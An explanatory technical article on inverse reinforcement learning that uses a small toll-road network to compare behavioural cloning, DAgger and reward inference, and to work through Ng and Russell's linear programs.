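# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from human demonstrations

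## The problem: what is given and what is sought

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, and the agent aims to collect a high total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects a high total, usually by trial and error. For chess, the designer can easily write a function that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In IRL, an observer sees how a person or agent, called the demonstrator (or "expert" in many papers), has acted and tries to infer what reward the demonstrator was pursuing.

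Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Related questions are older. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace one line of research back to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control, and another to economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices. Rust published an early model in that field in 1987. Economists want the preferences mainly to predict responses to untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car buyers wanted under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and then computed how the car market would look under other tax rates.

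### Why look for a reward at all

Russell's interest in IRL was partly scientific. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021), he suggested that IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify directly. Researchers had already used reinforcement learning to model foraging in bees and song in birds. Such a model needs a reward function, but an animal's reward function can't be observed directly, so the modeller either guesses it or infers it from what the animal does. Current work on mice has the same motive. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) includes a method for recovering reward weights that change over time, as an animal's drives might, although the recovered rewards were checked only in settings with discrete states, where the calculation is tractable.

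The other motive comes from engineering, where writing a reward function by hand is often much harder than demonstrating the behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng admit that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify the weights. Even a goal that is easy to state in English may be hard to turn into a reward function. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the "true" reward in driving is something like personal happiness, which no one knows how to compute from the positions of cars.

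In practice, they report, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the robot behaves as intended. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a freeway. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for one that takes it further away. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, each of which needs more terms and more tuning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that an optimiser may also exploit a badly chosen reward in ways the designer did not want.

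Animal modellers and engineers can often list the factors that matter, but they don't know the factors' relative weights.

### Markov decision processes

Most IRL work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. A small road network illustrates these parts. A driver travels from S to G and can pass through two junctions, A and B. Each road takes some time to drive and may have a toll.

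| Road | Time (tens of minutes) | Toll (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 1 | 0 |
| A to G | 1 | 3 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 |
| S to B | 3 | 0 |
| B to G | 1 | 0 |

The states are the four places, and the actions in each state are the roads that leave it. The dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Here they are trivial, since the road from S to A always leads to A. But in a grid world where Abbeel and Ng tested their method, 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

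The reward R(s, a) is the number the driver earns by taking action a in state s. Some papers attach the reward to the state alone, or to the state, the action and the state that follows; for most purposes the difference is a matter of bookkeeping. In the road network the reward is a cost with a minus sign:

R = −(w₁ × time + w₂ × toll)

The number w₁ is how much the driver minds ten minutes on the road, and w₂ is how much the driver minds paying a dollar.

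A policy π is a rule for acting. It gives, for each state, either one action or a probability π(a | s) for each action. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is one recorded sequence of states and actions: (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), and so on. The value of the policy is the total reward it can expect to earn, with later rewards scaled down by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

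E denotes the average over all trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probability. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 73% of the same reward now. Discounting models a preference for earlier rewards and keeps the total finite when a process never ends. A trip from S to G ends after two or three roads, so we don't need discounting in this example and set γ = 1.

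The ordinary, forward problem is to find the best policy given all five parts. The network has three routes, and the weights determine which is best. The last three columns of the table give each route's total reward for three drivers, who mind ten minutes as much as paying $3, $1.50 and $0.50 respectively.

| Route | Time | Toll | w = (3, 1) | w = (1.5, 1) | w = (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
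| SAG | 2 | 3 | −9 | −6 | −4 |
| SABG | 3 | 1 | −10 | −5.5 | −2.5 |
| SBG | 4 | 0 | −12 | −6 | −2 |

The hurried driver pays the $3 toll, the patient one avoids tolls altogether, and the one in between takes the middle route.

A large MDP has too many routes to list, so algorithms work backwards from the value of later states to the value of earlier ones. In the middle column, only one road leaves B, with a reward of −1.5. From A, the direct road to G gives −1.5 − 3 = −4.5, while the road to B gives −1.5 − 1 = −2.5, plus −1.5 from B, for a total of −4. The driver at A should therefore go to B. From S, going to A gives −1.5 − 4 = −5.5 and going to B gives −4.5 − 1.5 = −6, so the best plan starts towards A. The numbers compared at each junction are action values, written Q(s, a), which give the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on.

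### The inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an MDP without its reward function, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R. The observer has the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor, along with a set D of trajectories that the demonstrator produced. Arora and Doshi formally define the task as finding the reward function that best explains those trajectories, or that best explains the demonstrator's policy if the observer knows all of it. In the road network, the observer has the map, with every time and toll, and a log of the driver's trips, but not the weights w₁ and w₂.

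A full policy is rarely available, because it would have to cover every situation, including those the demonstrator never met. Recorded trajectories are easier to get, and Arora and Doshi point to existing data sets of cars merging onto real freeways. Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for a policy known in full and a third for the more realistic case of a finite set of trajectories.

Which reward "best explains" the behaviour depends on how the demonstrator is assumed to turn rewards into actions. Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Abbeel and Ng, in their later encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), described it as "(nearly) optimal", and allowing for near-optimal behaviour changes the methods considerably. Even if the behaviour is strictly optimal, many rewards fit it, including a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every route equally good.

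### Linear rewards and feature expectations

With no restriction on the reward, the observer has one unknown number for every state and action. That is five for the road network and a hopeless quantity for a real city. The usual restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known measurements:

R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

The observer chooses the reward features φ₁ to φ_k in advance and has to infer the weights w₁ to w_k. For driving, a feature might record whether the car has just hit another one, or whether it is in the middle lane. Gammelli and colleagues suggest speed limits and stop signs as features for a robot that learns to cross a city from someone else's routes. The reward has to be linear only in the weights, so a feature can be any function of the state and action. For example, an observer who thinks that long delays are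 disproportionately annoying can use the square of the delay. Researchers have assumed this linearity for more than twenty years, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still makes the assumption.

In the road network, the two features are time and toll. Both reduce the reward, so the minus sign stays outside the sum and the weights are positive.

Linearity has a consequence on which much of the early work depends. Start from the value of a policy:

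V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Put the weighted sum in place of the reward:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum over time. They are also the same on every trajectory, so they come out of the average:

V(π) = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

What remains inside the brackets contains no weights at all. It is a list of k numbers, one for each feature, and each is the expected discounted total of that feature when the agent follows π. These numbers are the feature expectations of the policy, written μ(π), and so

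V(π) = w · μ(π)

The identity splits value into a part that depends only on the agent's behavior and a part that depends only on its reward function. An observer can measure the first part without knowing the reward function.

Measuring it takes only an average. For m recorded trajectories, add up the discounted features along each one and divide the sum of these totals by m:

μ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

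The index i runs over trajectories and t over steps. If the process never ends, the observer has to cut each record off, and discounting limits the resulting error. Abbeel and Ng give a formula for the cut-off. With γ = 0.99 and features between 0 and 1, stopping after 688 steps changes each feature's discounted total by at most 0.1, out of a possible 100.

### Two drivers

Two drivers use the road network. The steady driver takes SABG every day, so every trip has the same totals and the feature expectations are (3, 1), meaning thirty minutes and one dollar.

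The varying driver takes SAG on 20% of days, SABG on 60% and SBG on 20%. Averaging the route totals gives

- time: 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.0
- toll: 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.2

and so μ = (3.0, 1.2). As a policy, this driver leaves S towards A with probability 0.8. At A the driver continues to B with probability 0.75 and pays for the direct road otherwise. The same feature expectations come out if one counts roads instead of routes. The driver uses S to A and B to G on 80% of days, A to B on 60%, and each of the other two roads on 20%. Multiplying each road's time and toll by how often the driver uses it, and adding up, again gives 3.0 and 1.2. Arora and Doshi define feature expectations in this second way, through the frequency with which a policy visits each state, and it is the more practical way when there are too many routes to list.

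A short record gives only an estimate. Suppose the observer watches the varying driver for five days and happens to see SAG twice and SABG three times. The average is then (2.6, 1.8), which makes the driver look more willing to pay tolls than they really are. More days would correct this. Abbeel and Ng worked out how many trajectories are enough for their algorithm to do almost as well as the demonstrator, with high probability. That number grows a little faster than the number of features and does not depend on the number of states.

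Feature expectations are useful because they reduce a long record to k numbers. A year of the varying driver's trips is 365 routes, but the observer can replace them all with (3.0, 1.2) when judging any candidate weights. If w = (1.5, 1), that driver's policy is worth −(1.5 × 3.0 + 1 × 1.2) = −5.7 a day, against −5.5 for the steady driver. The observer can test other weights with the same calculation, without going back to the log. Abbeel and Ng's grid world had 16,384 cells but only 64 features, one for each block of 256 cells.

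The reduction keeps everything relevant to value but may lose other information. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same total under every possible w, even if they use different roads. Little is lost in this small network, because only one mixture of the three routes averages to (3.0, 1.2). If there were a second road from B to G with the same time and no toll, we could no longer tell from the two numbers which of the two roads the driver prefers. There can also be too few features. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of infers the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. Its reward function has 360 million parameters, compared with two in the example, and it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

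The varying driver is harder to explain than the steady one because, as Rawat and Rust note, an optimal policy generally picks a single action in each state, whereas recorded behaviour tends to vary. A strictly optimal driver would vary among the three routes only if they were equally good, which requires both weights to be zero. Many methods therefore assume a weaker kind of rationality. A soft-optimal policy, also called Boltzmann-rational, chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), so that better actions are likelier but not certain. As σ increases from near zero to very large values, the policy goes from almost always taking the best action to choosing almost evenly among all actions.

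## Deciding whether to copy the actions or infer the reward

Suppose a company wants a self-driving car to choose routes from S to G the way the varying driver does. It can use behavioural cloning, which trains the car to take each road as often as the driver took it in the log. Or it can use IRL to infer from the log how much the driver minds time and tolls, and have the car plan its own routes with those weights.

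Copying the actions and inferring the reward are both ways to do imitation learning, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. It is also sometimes called learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. Arora and Doshi treat IRL as one way to imitate and note that other ways need not recover a reward. IRL also has uses outside imitation. For example, a biologist who infers what a mouse wants usually doesn't intend to reproduce its behaviour. Adversarial imitation trains a policy until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. It uses some of the mathematics of IRL but usually keeps only the policy.

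### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats the log as a set of labelled examples, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. The learner looks for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

maximise Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ | sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum. It also penalizes overconfidence heavily, because a policy that assigns zero probability to an action the demonstrator took scores minus infinity.

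In 100 days of trips that exactly match the varying driver's long-run proportions, the driver goes from S to A on 80 days and from S to B on 20. If p is the clone's probability of going from S to A, the terms for S in the sum add up to 80 log p + 20 log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. The driver continues from A to B on 60 of the 80 days, so the same calculation gives that move a probability of 0.75. With so few states, cloning amounts to counting how often the driver takes each action in each state, so it reproduces chance patterns in a short record. A clone trained on the five-day log, which has two trips by SAG and three by SABG, would learn never to go from S to B.

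In larger problems, a neural network or another function computes the probabilities, so that similar states get similar actions. An early example is Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, from around 1990, which learned to steer a vehicle from a person's driving. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is also cloning, with the next piece of text as the action.

The cloning objective contains no reward, no value and no dynamics, which makes it much cheaper than IRL.

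| | Behavioural cloning | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Data | States and the actions taken in them | The same |
| Dynamics | None | A model of them, or a chance to try policies in the environment |
| Designer's choices | The form of the policy | The form of the reward (usually its features) and a model of how the demonstrator chooses |
| Computation | One supervised fit | Usually many rounds of planning, one for each candidate reward |
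| Result | A policy | A reward function, which yields a policy through planning |

The two approaches often differ most in computation. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that many IRL methods repeat planning or policy optimisation every time the candidate reward changes. In the road network, that means comparing a few numbers at two junctions. But according to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, each round may take thousands or millions of steps in the environment if the learner has to plan by reinforcement learning.

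### Compounding error

The best-known objection to cloning is that errors compound over long tasks. A clone learns from states that the demonstrator visited, but when it acts, its own choices determine which states come next. If it has a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step, about 63% of 100-step runs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A single wrong action may do little harm by itself, but it can lead to a state that appears nowhere in the data, where the next error is much more likely. Pomerleau already noticed this problem with ALVINN. People keep to the middle of the road, so recordings of good driving contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge.

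In the worst case, every step after the clone's first error is also wrong. At the same 1% rate, each doubling of the run's length then more than triples the expected number of wrong steps, from 3 in 25 steps to 11 in 50 and 37 in 100.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general version. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of a policy. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

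J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the T opportunities to make a first error, and the other from the steps that such an error can affect. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. No policy can cost more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite problems in which the extra cost actually grows with the square of the length.

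Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects labels in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's trajectories.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

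After N rounds, DAgger keeps the policy that does best on validation data. The demonstrator can also take the controls for a share of the steps in early rounds, when a poor policy would otherwise spend its time in states that a competent one never sees. The guarantee is

J(DAgger) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε_N + a constant

where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected over all N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. If the demonstrator can undo any slip within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. With u = 3, a 1% error rate adds at most 3 over 100 steps, plus the constant. But if a slip is fatal, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better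 than the one for cloning.

Ross and colleagues tested the method in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered round a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned to steer from the images. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover. DAgger added one lap of labels per round, and after 15 rounds its controller never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the clone often got stuck when it stood right against one. DAgger's controller got into that situation in the early rounds, the planner supplied labels for it, and the controller learned to get out. It covered about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,250 units long.

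The gain was much smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time with the guess at the previous letter as a clue. A learner trained with correct previous letters got 83.6% of characters right, and DAgger got 85.5%. The previous guess is only a small part of the input there, so after an early mistake the later inputs are still similar to those in training. Compounding error is even less of a problem in the road network, where a trip takes two or three steps and the driver has visited every junction, so it is no reason to prefer IRL there.

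DAgger requires a demonstrator who is available during training and can say what they would do in situations they would not have got into, so an archive of old trips is not enough. With IRL, a planner that knows the dynamics can work out how to get back to the road, provided the inferred reward is right for the states beside the road, where the demonstrator never went.

### When cloning avoids the penalty

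For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard reason to distrust cloning on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) considerably weakened that reason by showing that, under certain conditions, cloning with the logarithmic objective given above can avoid the penalty for length.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the dynamics' probability for each next state. The dynamics are the same for every policy, so the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability also gives the recorded trajectories the highest probability. Fitting the policy one action at a time therefore also fits the distribution over whole trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) reports that Foster and colleagues showed that the squared Hellinger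 distance between the clone's distribution and the demonstrator's then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If two distributions over trajectories are close, their average total rewards are also close, whatever the reward function.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They take a per-step error rate ε as given and allow for errors falling in different runs, so the chance of an error somewhere in a run of T steps can be as high as Tε. Foster and colleagues bound the difference between whole runs directly, from the number of trajectories. A longer trajectory contains more labelled steps, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer.

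Viano and colleagues state the result as a number of demonstrations. To come within g of the demonstrator's expected total reward, cloning needs on the order of

T² log|Π| / g²

trajectories, where |Π| is the number of policies it chooses among and each step earns between 0 and 1. The T² looks like the old penalty, but it only reflects the scale of the rewards, since a run of T steps can earn up to T. If the target is to come within 5% of that maximum, then g = 0.05T, the T² cancels, and the number is about 400 log|Π| (up to a constant) for a task of any length.

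The two main conditions are that the candidates include the demonstrator's policy and that there are not too many of them. If a learner used a separate rule for each step, for instance, it would have more candidates to choose from in longer tasks, and log|Π| would reintroduce the dependence on task length.

Viano and colleagues report that Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) found errors compounding again when the first condition fails, meaning that no candidate matches the demonstrator. Viano and colleagues also describe work by Sriraman and colleagues (2026) on logs where some recorded actions come from a different policy. Methods that fit a policy to such a log can need exponentially many demonstrations, and querying the demonstrator avoids this. The first condition very likely failed in the two video games too, because both learners were linear and the Mario planner used information that its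 learner did not have.

IRL can need far fewer demonstrations than cloning when it knows the dynamics and the right features. Viano and colleagues also give a bound for a method by Syed and Schapire (2007), which knows the dynamics and assumes a reward that is linear in d features. It needs on the order of T² log d / g² trajectories, the same expression as for cloning but with the number of features in place of the number of policies. In Abbeel and Ng's grid world, log d is about 4 for the 64 features, whereas log|Π| is about 22,700 for a clone that may pick any of four moves in each of the 16,384 cells. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a sensible clone would share information between cells and need far fewer demonstrations than that figure implies. For soft-optimal demonstrators, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that IRL with linear rewards attains the 1/n rate that Foster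 and colleagues had established for cloning, which is faster than the 1/√n rate in earlier IRL results.

### When the learner is too small to copy the demonstrator

Viano and colleagues tested what happens when a learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. They used four standard control tasks, including CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. In each task, the demonstrator was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners also had two hidden layers, of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units. Methods that learn from a fixed log received ten demonstrator trajectories, and interactive methods had ten rounds in which the demonstrator labelled the learner's own trajectories. They repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

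With 64 units, cloning and DAgger both did well in all four tasks, as Foster and colleagues' result would suggest. Both got worse as the networks shrank. The demonstrator's labels did not prevent DAgger's decline, because better data can't make up for a network that is too small to represent the policy.

The team's own method, OVI, did best at every network size and still performed well with two units per layer. Like DAgger, OVI queries the demonstrator in states the learner visits, but it uses the answers to find a value function rather than copying them. It looks for the value function that makes the demonstrator's actions look as much better as possible than the learner's, shifts the learner towards actions with high values, and repeats. The network then has to represent only how good each action is, which can be simpler to learn than what the demonstrator does, for example when several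 actions are equally good and the demonstrator picks among them by habit. SPOIL, an earlier value-based method that works from a fixed log, generally deteriorated faster than OVI as the networks shrank, so both interaction and a value function were needed to make up for a small network in these experiments. The tasks are small simulated ones, and Viano and colleagues leave open whether OVI would help in compressing language models, where small learners are common.

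One of their proofs uses a family of two-step problems in which the learner knows the reward function exactly but not the dynamics. Even if the learner can query the demonstrator, it needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states, because the reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. An inferred reward therefore helps a learner act only if it also has a model of the dynamics, or enough experience to build one.

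### Roadworks between A and B

All these results are for a learner that faces the same task as the demonstrator. The main argument for inferring a reward applies when the task changes.

Suppose roadworks raise the time from A to B from 1 to 3, or from ten minutes to thirty. A clone of the varying driver has learned to go to A with probability 0.8 when at S, and to B with probability 0.75 when at A. Neither probability depends on how long any road takes, so the clone still drives SABG on 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of days, although that route now takes fifty minutes.

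IRL would have returned weights instead. If we assume the driver follows a soft-optimal policy with σ = 1, the weights that reproduce the driver's habits are w = (3 ln 3, 2 ln 3), or about 3.30 for ten minutes and 2.20 for a dollar, so the driver values ten minutes at $1.50. In a network like this one, where taking a given road always leads to the same place, a soft-optimal driver who accounts for their own later randomness takes each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The table gives those totals in multiples of ln 3.

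| Route | Reward before | Reward after | Trips before | Trips after, with the weights | Trips after, by the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | −12 | −12 | 20% | 49.9% | 20% |
| SABG | −11 | −17 | 60% | 0.2% | 60% |
| SBG | −12 | −12 | 20% | 49.9% | 20% |

Before the roadworks, SABG is better than each of the other two routes by ln 3, so it is three times as likely as either and gets 60% of trips, while they get 20% each. Afterwards it is worse than each by 5 ln 3, so it is 3⁵ = 243 times less likely than either, and its share falls to 1/(243 + 1 + 243), or one trip in 487.

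The clone's trips now average 42 minutes and $1.20 in tolls, compared with 30 minutes and $1.50 for trips planned using the inferred reward weights. Based on how the driver values time, the clone's routes waste about $1.50 a day.

The useful result of IRL here is the pair of weights. They still apply because they are weights on minutes and dollars, and the new minutes can be read from the map. If an observer had instead inferred a separate reward for each road, the reward for the road from A to B would now be out of date.

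Roadworks change a feature of one road without changing the dynamics, but closing the road from A to B changes the dynamics too. A clone that reaches A must then take the direct road to G, so it drives SAG on 80% of days and SBG on 20%. The weights predict an even split because the two routes are equally good. The clone makes its error at S, one junction before the closure, because it cannot connect the choice at S with what is available later. The error doesn't give the driver a worse route here, but a traffic planner who used the clone to forecast tolls on the road from A to G would overestimate them by more than half.

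Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier dynamics, may make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward function can stay the same. If the new environment has additional states, the learner may only have to extend the reward to cover them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe cloning as learning how the demonstrator acts and IRL as learning why, and they also expect IRL to generalise better when the dynamics or the task change.

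This clone could learn to avoid a slow road if it were given the current road times as inputs, provided those times vary in the log, for example because the road from A to B was jammed on some days. But if the road took ten minutes on every recorded day, the log contains no evidence of how the driver's choice depends on that time, and the clone's behaviour at thirty minutes is a guess.

IRL doesn't need such days because it assumes that ten minutes matter equally wherever the driver spends them. The three routes already differ in time and toll, so IRL can infer the trade-off from ordinary trips. A clone could be built on the same assumption. It would add up the time and toll of each route, choose routes with probability proportional to exp(−(w₁ × time + w₂ × toll)), and fit w₁ and w₂ to the log. This clone would adapt to the roadworks, but it would effectively be IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour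 prove a formal equivalence of this kind.

So the advantage comes from the assumption about what stays constant, and that assumption may be false. The driver may dislike time spent in roadworks more than time spent in ordinary driving. Or SABG may pass a bakery the driver likes, so the true share of trips using it after the roadworks could be far above one in 487. No recorded trip took fifty minutes, so the one-in-487 estimate is an extrapolation, and it is about as trustworthy as the claim that the driver cares only about time and tolls.

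### A decision procedure

If there is a log of actions and the learner will do the same task in the same environment, a clone is a good place to start. Training one takes little compute, and current theory gives no general reason to expect an interactive method to do better if the model is flexible enough to represent the demonstrator and there are enough trajectories. Testing the clone means letting it act, in simulation if errors are dangerous, because its error rate on held-out demonstrations covers only states the demonstrator visited. That error rate estimates the ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound. The clone in Super Mario Bros. performed badly in states its demonstrator never entered.

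If the cloned policy goes wrong in unfamiliar states and a demonstrator is available, DAgger is the next method to try. A larger network is also worth trying where possible, since DAgger did not compensate for a small one in Viano and colleagues' experiments. If the network has to stay small, a value-based interactive method is more promising than DAgger. If there is no demonstrator but there is a good simulator, IRL becomes attractive even for an unchanged task, because the learner can practise recovering from its own mistakes.

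If the task will change, the choice depends on whether the log already contains changes of the same kind. A clone with the right inputs may be enough for a delivery firm that has years of trips in all kinds of traffic. No such records exist for a bridge that has not opened yet or a tax rate no one has tried, so inferring a reward is worth the effort in those cases.

The case for inferring the reward is stronger when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. A clone outputs the demonstrator's actions, but a robot arm with three joints can't carry out the movements of a human shoulder. Similarly, a lorry that is banned from the road from S to A can't follow the varying driver's policy at S, but it can use the driver's weights on time and tolls if the lorry's owner has the same preferences. Arora and Doshi expect a reward to transfer unchanged when the two agents share an environment,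 actions and goals, and to be a useful starting point when these differ slightly.

Predicting what someone will do requires inferring a reward only when conditions change. If a driver's route varies but the roads stay the same, counting how often the driver has taken each route is enough to forecast tomorrow's. Arora and Doshi's examples of prediction by IRL include the routes of taxi drivers and a robot that had to get past a guarded perimeter. The robot learned the patrollers' preferences and route to avoid them rather than imitate them.

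Explaining behavior always requires inferring a reward. A driver can confirm or dispute the finding that they value ten minutes at $1.50, but can hardly do the same with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.75. The finding is useful, though, only if the data rule out other rewards that would explain the trips equally well.

A reward can also help a learner do better than its demonstrator, whereas a clone copies the demonstrator's lapses. With the inferred weights, the best plan on the original roads is to take SABG every day, which saves 20 cents a day compared with the driver's own mix of routes. This is an improvement if the driver took the other routes by mistake, but not if the driver took SBG on Fridays to pick up a child, since the new plan would skip the pickup.

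IRL requires a model of the dynamics or a safe place to try policies, features that plausibly cover what the demonstrator cares about, and enough computing power to plan repeatedly. These should be checked before committing to it. Training a clone is useful even when IRL is chosen, because the IRL policy should at least match the clone on the original task. If it falls well short, the features or the model of the demonstrator are probably wrong.

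## Fitting the weights when the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal

The earliest IRL methods for inferring the two weights from a log of trips assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. This assumption suits the steady driver, who takes SABG every day, better than the driver whose route varies.

### When a policy is optimal

A policy is optimal if and only if taking a different action once, and following the policy from then on, never gives a higher value. If no single deviation helps, no series of them does either, because the agent can drop the last deviation without loss, then the one before it, and so on.

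The steady driver has only two deviations to consider, since just one road leaves B.

- At A, continuing through B gives −(2w₁ + w₂) and the direct road gives −(w₁ + 3w₂). Continuing is at least as good if w₁ ≤ 2w₂.
- At S, going to A and then following the usual route gives −(3w₁ + w₂), and going to B gives −4w₁. Going to A is at least as good if w₂ ≤ w₁.

So SABG is optimal exactly when w₂ ≤ w₁ ≤ 2w₂, which means the driver values ten minutes at between $1 and $2. A longer log would not narrow this range, because every trip in it would be the same.

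Ng and Russell stated the condition for any finite MDP. They attach the reward to states and relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes action 1 everywhere. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let Pₐ be the matrix whose row for state s gives the probabilities of each next state after action a. The values V of the demonstrator's policy then satisfy

V = R + γP₁V, and so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

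where I is the identity matrix. Taking another action a once gives R + γPₐV instead. The reward R appears on both sides and cancels, so no deviation helps if P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Putting in the expression for V gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

R is the only unknown here, and it enters linearly. With N states and m actions, there are N(m − 1) linear inequalities, which standard software can handle even when N is in the thousands.

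The zero reward satisfies all the inequalities, and so does any constant reward, because every state then has the same value. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, notes that a linear programming solver given the inequalities without an objective could return zero. Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the solutions.

### Ng and Russell's linear programs

Their rule prefers rewards that make the demonstrator's actions clearly better than the alternatives, and among those it prefers small rewards. When the observer knows the whole policy and can list the states, the program is

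maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

The minimum is over the actions the demonstrator did not take, so the first sum adds up the margin over the next-best action in each state. Doubling every reward doubles every margin, so without the bound R_max the objective could grow forever. The size penalty, weighted by an adjustable λ, tends to set the reward to exactly zero in most states. Minimums and absolute values are not linear, but a solver can handle them through extra variables. For example, it can maximise a variable tₛ constrained to be no larger than any margin in state s. Parr's version adds up the margins over all the alternatives instead of just the next best.

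Ng and Russell's second program is for state spaces too large to list. It uses a reward that is linear in known features and checks the condition only in a sample of states. With a limited set of features, there may be no weights except zero that make the demonstrator's policy optimal everywhere, so the program allows violations but penalizes them. According to Mario Martin's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a positive margin counts once towards the objective and a negative margin counts double. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1.

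Doubling negative margins matters even in the road network. The steady driver's margins are w₁ − w₂ at S and 2w₂ − w₁ at A, which add up to w₂. Without the doubling, the weights (0.5, 1) would score 1, the same as (1, 1), even though a driver with weights (0.5, 1) should take SBG. Doubling the negative margin at S reduces the score of (0.5, 1) to 0.5.

The last of the three algorithms needs only recorded trajectories. It starts with a random policy and estimates the values of that policy and the demonstrator's by averaging over trajectories. A linear program then finds the weights under which the demonstrator does best relative to the policies found so far. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, that policy is added to the comparison set, and the process repeats. Parr calls this algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

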